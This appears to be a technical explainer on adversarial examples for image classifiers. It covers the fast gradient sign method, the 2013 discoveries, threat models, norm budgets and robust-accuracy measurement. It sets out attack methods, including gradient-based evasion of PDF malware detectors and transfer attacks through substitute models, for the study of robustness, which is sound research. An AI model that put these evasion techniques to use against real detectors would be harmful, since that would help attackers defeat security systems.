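# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: the fast gradient sign and projected gradient attacks, and how robustness to pixel perturbations is measured

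## Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier that recognised the original now gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the notes to a lecture at MIT, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) show a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner once they have added a faint pattern of noise, although a person still sees the same pig. Since 2013 researchers have produced such images for a wide range of classifiers, but they have had much less success in building classifiers that resist them.

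### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each colour pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 scales them to between 0 and 1. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high therefore becomes a vector $x$ of $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ numbers in $[0,1]$. Changing the image means adding a perturbation $\delta$, a vector of the same length.

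This research often uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 values). Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs, and *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives their size as 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 values each.

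Most of the classifiers at issue are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose outcome depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, written together as $\theta$. For a task with $k$ classes the network computes $k$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_k$, one per class. These are the logits. They can take any value, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

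$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss on an image whose true class is $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that class, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

### Two gradients

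Training lowers this loss by changing the weights while the images stay fixed. The gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and the training procedure repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. In an attack, as Mądry and colleagues set out, the attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

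$$\text{training: } \min_\theta L(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is a list of 3,072 numbers, each of which is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases.

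That list costs little to compute. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for weight gradients, works backwards through the network from the loss, and one further step takes it to the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built an attack, the fast gradient sign method, on a single such computation. For the cross-entropy loss the chain rule gives the input gradient a readable form:

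$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \left(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]\right) \nabla_x z_i$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ equals 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. A step along this gradient lowers the true class's logit and raises each other logit in proportion to the probability the network already assigns to that class. If the network puts nearly all its probability on the right class, every coefficient in the sum is close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes. It then gives an attacker little guidance, even where a small change to the image would flip the label.

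Mądry and colleagues think it is unsurprising that such attacks work. Training minimises the average loss over images drawn from some distribution, and that average doesn't account for an adversary who picks the image with the highest loss in the neighbourhood of a given one. Training therefore doesn't require a network to be stable under tiny changes, though people expect this of a network with excellent test results.

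### The definition

Take an image $x$ with true label $y$ which the classifier $f$ labels correctly, so that $f(x) = y$. An adversarial example is an image $x' = x + \delta$ that satisfies

$$x' \in [0,1]^d, \qquad D(x, x') \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne y,$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance, usually the size of $\delta$ in one of a few standard norms, and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give essentially this definition and spell out the assumption behind it, which is that changes within the budget leave the true class of the picture alone. If they did not, the new label might be no mistake at all. (Papers vary on one detail: some drop the condition that the classifier got the original right, and count any change of label.)

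The assumption that a classifier should ignore small perturbations is hard to dispute when the camera or file format would have discarded the change. Digital images often store 8 bits per value, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, and so lose everything finer than 1/255 of the range. Larger perturbation budgets depend on a judgement about what people can see or would still recognise.

### The discovery in 2013

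People deliberately fooled classifiers well before anyone did it to a deep network. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. The idea then spread that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade.

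Biggio, Corona and colleagues refuted that idea in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; online copy 2017). Their classifiers compute a score $g(x)$, positive for a malicious item and negative for a legitimate one. The attacker starts from a malicious item and takes small steps down the gradient of $g$, projecting the item back onto the edge of the permitted region whenever a step goes beyond the permitted distance. To demonstrate the attack, they trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier before the deep learning boom, to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST. The attack altered a "3" until the machine classified it as a "7", though the result only weakly resembled a 7.

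The main practical target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Adding keywords to a PDF is easy, but removing them without breaking the file is hard, so the attack only added them. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. An attacker with no access to the detector's internals did nearly as well by collecting just 100 files, labeling them with the detector's outputs, training a substitute on them and attacking the substitute.

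Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, though they were not studying attacks. Biggio and Roli recount that the group wanted to understand what deep networks learn, so it looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting to see different backgrounds or reshaped objects. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. The paper called the altered images "adversarial examples", the term still used today.

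Their search starts from an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ of the experimenter's choice:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + \delta) = l, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The condition $f(x+\delta) = l$ is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no useful slope. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. In the form that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives to the problem, they minimise

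$$c \cdot \|\delta\|_2^2 + L(\theta, x + \delta, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The loss here refers to the wrong label $l$, so lowering it makes the network more likely to choose that label. The constant $c$ sets how heavily distance from the original image is penalised. A large $c$ keeps the image close to the original but may leave the label unchanged, while a small $c$ produces the wrong label with a bigger change. For each trial value of $c$, they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. They searched over $c$ for the closest image that carried the wrong label. The 2013 text describes this as finding the minimum $c$, which cannot be quite right when $c$ multiplies the size of the perturbation. Because the loss of a neural network is not convex, the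 result is approximate, and a closer adversarial example may exist.

The method succeeded on every network and image tested. It made AlexNet, the network that had made deep learning famous in the 2012 ImageNet competition, classify assorted photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065. This is the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and it equals less than two of the 255 brightness steps. On MNIST, distortions of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

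The two 2013 papers also set up the optimisation differently, and both approaches are still in use. Biggio and colleagues maximise the classifier's score for the wrong class within a fixed distance of the original input. Szegedy and colleagues choose the wrong class first, then look for the smallest change that produces it. Biggio and Roli argue that the first approach suits security testing, since a real attacker has no reason to stop just across the boundary, and that the second measures how sensitive a network is.

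More strangely, Szegedy and colleagues found that an image made to fool one network often fools others. They split the MNIST training set in half and trained two small networks of different shapes on the first half and a third small network on the second. Then they made adversarial examples for the first network and tested all three on them. The table gives the share that each network misclassified.

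| Change to the test images | Network under attack | Different shape, same training half | Same shape, other training half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful perturbations (average size 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations have a modest effect on the network trained on the other half of the training images, whose error on clean test images was already 2.1%. Slightly larger perturbations have a clear effect. The two halves share no images, so overfitting to particular training images cannot explain this. A perturbation that an attacker computes on their own model may therefore work on a model they have never seen, which is the basis of the transfer attack.

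### Reasons for studying them

Carlini and colleagues separate three motives for studying adversarial examples that papers often conflate. The most obvious is security. Someone who profits from a classifier's mistakes will look for them, for example to disguise malware as a harmless file or get an advertisement past an ad-blocker. Carlini and colleagues give less weight to the best-known scenario, in which altered road signs mislead a self-driving car, because few people would profit from it.

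Developers who don't expect attacks may still want to know how a system behaves in the worst case. Suppose a system fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. A deliberate search for failures can distinguish the two. If a capable adversary tries to cause a failure and cannot, one is unlikely to happen by chance.

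Classifiers match or exceed human accuracy on some image tasks, but perturbations can reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing, and human accuracy would not fall that far. To Carlini and colleagues, this suggests that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and it makes robustness a measure of progress separate from accuracy. The contrast is not absolute, since some adversarial examples also seem to fool people who see an image only briefly.

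The right robustness test depends on why robustness is being measured. A spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model needs a different evaluation from a car's vision system, where the worst case matters most.

### Why robustness is hard to measure

Ordinary accuracy is easy to estimate by running the classifier on a few thousand test images and counting the correct labels. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, and there are far too many perturbations to check one by one. Even if each of the 3,072 stored values in a CIFAR-10 image can only stay the same or move one step up or down, the image has $3^{3072}$ possible versions, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Carlini and colleagues describe the exact worst case as computable in theory but usually intractable.

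Randomly sampling altered versions of an image rarely finds adversarial examples, because they sit in what Szegedy and colleagues describe as low-probability "pockets". Researchers therefore search for them, mostly by following the input gradient in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. A successful search shows that the classifier can be fooled on that image, since anyone can run it on the altered version and see the wrong label. A failed search is inconclusive, because it may have missed an adversarial example within the perturbation limit.

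If a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 4,000 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 55%. A better attack might lower that figure to 20%, or even to zero, but no attack can raise it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A mathematical proof can show this for particular images, but mostly for networks designed with such proofs in mind.

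From the beginning, failed attacks led researchers to overestimate how robust classifiers were. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDFs built on a nonlinear support vector machine, and their most aggressive evasion worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They supposed that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli attributed the failure to the attack, which was suited to linear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method to evade nonlinear detectors. The gradient method could also fail. When Biggio and colleagues first ran it against neural networks, the networks seemed much more robust than the support vector machines, because the score $g$ was nearly flat far from the decision boundary and the search stalled after a few steps. They added a term that pulled the search towards regions full of legitimate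 files, and far more of the malicious files then evaded the same networks.

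## Threat models: what the attacker may change and know

A threat model states what the attacker may change, what they know about the classifier and what result they want. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence itself. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with complete freedom can swap the picture for another. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If the designers of a defence claim that it resists perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.5, an adversarial example of length 3 does not refute the claim, though it may show that the claim is of little use.

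### Goals and knowledge

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives one particular wrong label, such as "ostrich" in the examples of Szegedy and colleagues. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so in theory the untargeted goal is never harder. In practice a targeted attack sometimes works better, because it raises the network's confidence in one wrong label, while many untargeted attacks only lower its confidence in the right one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network to withstand attack and then tried both kinds on it. An untargeted attack of 40 gradient steps left its accuracy at 93.2%, and the targeted version left it at 92.7%.

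Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the network's design, its weights and every detail of the defence, so they can compute the input gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, they may only be able to send the classifier images and read its output, which could be full probabilities or just a label. A transfer attack needs no queries. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converges within 100 or 1,000 steps, while a black-box attack that relies on queries may well need more than 100,000 of them.

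What the attacker knows about a network can greatly change its measured robustness. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and their strongest white-box attack cut this to 45.8%. Transfer attacks from a second network, trained in the same way from a different random start, cut it only to 64.2%. Transfer attacks from a network with the same architecture but ordinary training cut it only to 85.6%, so reporting only that test would have made the network look almost immune.

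Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker, who can do everything a black-box attacker can. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

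This may be too pessimistic for a particular product. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) mention a social network that bans users the first time they upload a prohibited picture, so an attacker gets very few queries. They also consider who moves first. Usually the defender commits to a classifier and the attacker responds. The reverse order favours the defender, who can collect the attacker's images and train on them.

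### Four measures of size

The remaining part of the threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make. Most papers on image classifiers define it by the size of the perturbation $\delta$, using one of four measures:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \ne 0\}$$

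For $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0, 0)$ they come to 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 2. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms are cases of the general formula $\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$, and $\ell_\infty$ is its limit as $p$ grows. The $\ell_0$ count is not strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count unchanged. For a budget $\epsilon$ the allowed perturbations form a ball, which has to be cut back wherever it would push a pixel value below 0 or above 1:

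$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \;\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^d\}$$

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit can change every value at once and has little reason to leave any unchanged, so a perturbation at the limit looks like faint grain over the whole picture. An $\ell_0$ limit restricts how many values the attacker may change but not by how much, so the picture stays intact except for scattered bright or dark specks. Perturbations at the $\ell_1$ limit also tend to be sparse, because one large change counts the same as many small ones with the same total, and the attacker does best to concentrate the change where the loss is most sensitive. The $\ell_2$ norm squares each change, which gives large changes more weight, so the attacker spreads the perturbation more widely, making it strong where the gradient is large and weak elsewhere.

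Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 matters most for $\ell_1$. With a budget of $\epsilon = 12$ and no limits, the most efficient step would change one value by 12, which is impossible on this scale. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best step that respects the limits. If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this step changes more than $2\epsilon$ values on average, or more than 24 for this budget, because a value typically has about half the range left to move in a given direction. Earlier $\ell_1$ attacks handled the limits only approximately and could not reach some allowed images, so they overestimated robustness.

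Researchers can also use values of $p$ other than 1, 2 and infinity. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked nine kinds of network on four image collections with values of $p$ from 1 to 2. For each combination they set $\epsilon$ so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value, which made the attacks equally effective, and then measured how sparse and how smooth the perturbations were. Smoothness rose with $p$ and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity mostly fell as $p$ grew, but it peaked near 1.3, not at 1 as the textbook association of $\ell_1$ with sparsity would suggest. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness was at values of $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5.

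The peak is partly an artefact, because Duhme and colleagues had to use a different attack algorithm at exactly $p = 1$, and the two algorithms produce visibly different patterns. The shape of a perturbation therefore depends on the search procedure as well as the norm. They also did not ask people whether sparse and smooth perturbations are harder to see.

### The usual budgets

A few budgets recur throughout this research. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or eight brightness steps, on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) used an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and an $\ell_1$ budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, and Croce and Hein took their $\ell_1$ budget from that paper. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers,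 set budgets of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of robustness.

These numbers have little justification. Croce and colleagues take them as "established in the literature" and add that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed set. Duhme and colleagues observe that researchers often pick $\epsilon$ arbitrarily and defend it by looking at a few altered images.

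The three CIFAR-10 budgets also describe very different attackers. Suppose that an attacker uses the $\ell_\infty$ budget in full and changes all 3,072 values by 8/255. Then

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = 3072 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 96.4,$$

about three and a half times the $\ell_2$ budget and eight times the $\ell_1$ budget. The table gives the sizes of this perturbation and three others, with the figures that exceed their budget in bold.

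| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | $\ell_\infty$ (budget 0.031) | $\ell_2$ (budget 0.5) | $\ell_1$ (budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | **1.74** | **96.4** |
| Every value moves by 2.3/255 | 0.009 | 0.5 | **27.7** |
| One value moves by 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twelve values move by 1 | **1** | **3.46** | 12 |

An attacker who uses the whole $\ell_2$ budget on one value changes it by 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Changing twelve values by 1 could turn four pixels from black to white, which anyone would see on such a small image. None of the three allowed sets contains another, so a high score under one budget doesn't guarantee a high score under either of the others.

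Budgets are also hard to compare across image sizes. A change of 4/255 to every value of a 256-by-256 ImageNet photograph is half the CIFAR-10 limit per value, but its $\ell_2$ length is about 7, four times that of a CIFAR-10 change at the limit, because the photograph has more values.

### Robust accuracy as a worst case

With the allowed set fixed, robust accuracy has an exact definition. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

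$$\mathrm{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\delta \in \Delta(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\right].$$

An image counts as 0 if any allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. Leaving the image unchanged is always allowed, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The formula takes the worst case over perturbations for each image, then averages the results over all images.

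The formula also shows why an attack gives only an upper bound. An attack $A$ returns one perturbation $\delta_i^A$ for each image, and a minimum is never larger than any single value it covers, so

$$\mathrm{RA}(f) \le \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i + \delta_i^A) = y_i\right].$$

Several attacks together give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, provided that the experimenter counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each fool the classifier on 40 of 100 images, with no overlap, each alone gives an upper bound of 60%, but together they lower it to 20%.

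Computing exact robust accuracy for an $\ell_p$ ball is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Certificates, which prove that no allowed perturbation works on a given image, give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but this bound is often far below the accuracy measured under the best attack.

By definition, robust accuracy cannot rise when the attacker is allowed more changes or given more knowledge. If a paper reports higher accuracy against the stronger attacker, which Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion", its search has probably missed some adversarial examples.

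Large budgets provide another check on reported accuracy. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 or more can turn every image into the same grey rectangle. The classifier then gives them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes it is right at most 10% of the time. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against a 2015 result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing only with the one-step fast gradient sign method. Carlini and colleagues say that even noise of size 0.2, well below the 0.5 limit, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

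### Does the norm ball capture similarity?

These threat models use a small norm as a stand-in for "looks the same". It is a poor stand-in, partly because the norm ball excludes many harmless changes. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet for most images it is a large perturbation in every $\ell_p$ norm, because each pixel along an edge takes on its neighbour's brightness. Gilmer and colleagues tested harmless changes on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time nobody had broken within its $\ell_\infty$ budget. They let an attacker repaint only the background more than two pixels from the bright strokes. The digits remained legible, but the network labelled none of them correctly. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts.

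"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" objects mainly to the kind of attacker that researchers imagine. In well over fifty papers it identifies, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only by a perturbation with a small norm. The paper looks for a real system whose attackers need undetectable changes and finds no convincing example. People who stream a boxing match illegally crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it.

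An attacker may not need a perturbation. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images and waits for a mistake. Many defences raise robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy, which makes this attack easier. Goodfellow, a co-author of their paper, disagreed with part of this reasoning. He argued that security depends partly on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and that a predictable error may be worse than a larger number of scattered ones.

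The ball can also be too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small perturbations that change which digit people see. A classifier that keeps its original answer on such an image is wrong, but the usual score counts it as robust. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program searched for the closest image of another class, allowing slight rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

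| $\ell_\infty$ budget on MNIST | Program changed the digit | Researcher changed the digit by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The result at 0.4 is a problem for a network certified at that budget. Its designers had proved that it keeps the original label on at least 87% of test images under any perturbation within that budget. On the program's 100 images, the network matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is wrong when the perturbation has changed the digit.

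The $\ell_2$ distance is an imperfect measure of whether a change alters what an image shows, and a better measure is hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues show two alterations of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, both with an $\ell_2$ length of 19. One adds noise that nobody would notice, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple, so any $\ell_2$ limit that allows the first also allows the second. They also prove that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because such a distance would let anyone label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

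Defenders of the norm ball mostly accept these criticisms and make a more modest claim for it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call robustness within the ball a necessary but not sufficient condition, and value it because methods tested on the same ball can be compared exactly. They contrast this with attacks on language models, where researchers have no agreed limit on the input and struggle to compare results. The ball also makes scoring simple. Goodfellow and colleagues intended it as a toy problem in which every image near a labelled one inherits its label, so nobody has to check the altered images.

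Robustness inside the ball is necessary because an attacker with more freedom can still choose a small perturbation, so a classifier that fails inside the ball also fails against that attacker. This argument holds only if every image in the ball keeps its true class. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 appears to meet that condition, since the perturbations that Tramèr and colleagues cite as changing what people see measure 25/255 and 32/255. For ImageNet, they cite a perturbation of 16/255, four times the usual budget, that makes a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. The MNIST budget of 0.3 fails the condition. For at least a fifth of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues tested, some allowed perturbation changes the label people give, but a network with perfect robust accuracy at 0.3 would still give the original label, so the last few points of robust accuracy on MNIST are not worth pursuing.

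## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the simplest attack under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues derived an exact formula for the most damaging perturbation to a linear classifier, then applied it to neural networks. It worked so well that they concluded adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. Researchers still use FGSM, but this explanation has held up much less well.

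### The best perturbation for a linear score

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and chooses a class by comparing the total with a threshold. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score $w \cdot x$ by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. Each value contributes its own term to the sum, so the attacker can treat them one at a time, moving a value up by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and down by $\epsilon$ where it is negative:

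$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

No allowed perturbation does better, because no term can exceed $\epsilon |w_i|$.

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, weights that all have magnitude 0.01, and a maximum change of 8/255 per value, the attack moves the score by $3072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$. If each value instead goes up or down by 8/255 independently and with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score moves by zero on average, with a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 0.017$. Both perturbations change every value by the same amount, but the attack moves the score by about 55 times the standard deviation of the random perturbation's effect. That factor is $\sqrt{3072}$, so it grows with the size of the image.

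### From a linear score to a network

A network's loss is not linear in the pixels, but for a small enough perturbation it is close to linear:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The first term on the right is fixed. The second is a linear score whose weights are the entries of the input gradient, so the solution for the linear classifier applies directly:

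$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker then clips the image, setting pixel values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping makes some of the changes smaller and none larger, so the image stays within the perturbation budget.

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, which suits an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Under an $\ell_2$ budget the same reasoning gives a step along the gradient itself, scaled to length $\epsilon$.

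For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label $t$:

$$\delta = -\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\right)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues applied a step of this kind to images of pure random noise, and produced noise that a CIFAR-10 network labelled "airplane".

FGSM depends on the accuracy of the linear approximation. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes a single full-size step. If the gradient changes direction along the way, the step may miss adversarial examples that multi-step attacks would find by recomputing the gradient.

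For logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, FGSM is exact. Write the true class as $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)})$, which always falls as $y(w \cdot x + b)$ rises. Its input gradient is therefore a negative multiple of $y\,w$ at every image, and the signs never change. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the largest loss within the budget is

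$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b) + \epsilon \|w\|_1}\right)$$

An image stays correctly classified under every allowed perturbation if its margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is greater than $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, and otherwise FGSM moves it to the boundary or across. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore equal to the robust accuracy here, rather than only an upper bound on it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.25$. With more than two classes, FGSM is no longer guaranteed to find the worst perturbation even for linear scores, because one perturbation usually can't line up with the weights of every class at once.

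### The results of 2014

The table gives results for classifiers that distinguish all ten classes. A softmax classifier is the many-class version of logistic regression, and a maxout network is built from units that each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Classifier | Images | $\epsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
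| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The networks were also confident in their wrong answers. The MNIST perturbation is large enough to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues justified it on the grounds that the digits are nearly binary, ink or no ink, so people can still read them easily. The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to compare with results at 8/255 because preprocessing had changed the scale of the pixel values. The paper's single ImageNet illustration became the best-known picture in the field. It shows a panda that the network GoogLeNet labels a gibbon after each value changes by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is one brightness step of an 8-bit image.

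Nobody had designed these networks to resist attack, so the figures are of historical interest and are a poor guide to how FGSM affects a defended network. In a control experiment, a maxout network trained on digits with random noise of $\pm\epsilon$ on every pixel still had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM, hardly better than with no protection. The linear explanation predicts this result, because random noise almost never points in a damaging direction and so does little to train a network to resist perturbations that do.

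### The claim that networks are too linear

Before 2014, researchers usually attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, which might leave tiny pockets of wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear. If a linear score has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the attack changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed, so many invisible changes to pixels can add up to a large change in the score. On this account, neural networks have the same weakness because their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

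The best evidence for the linear explanation in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is that a formula derived for linear models reliably fools neural networks. The paper also plots the logits for one digit as the step size varies. They change nearly linearly, and the wrong label persists over a wide range of step sizes, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets. An RBF network, a strongly nonlinear classifier that responds only to images close to a stored pattern, was fooled on 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

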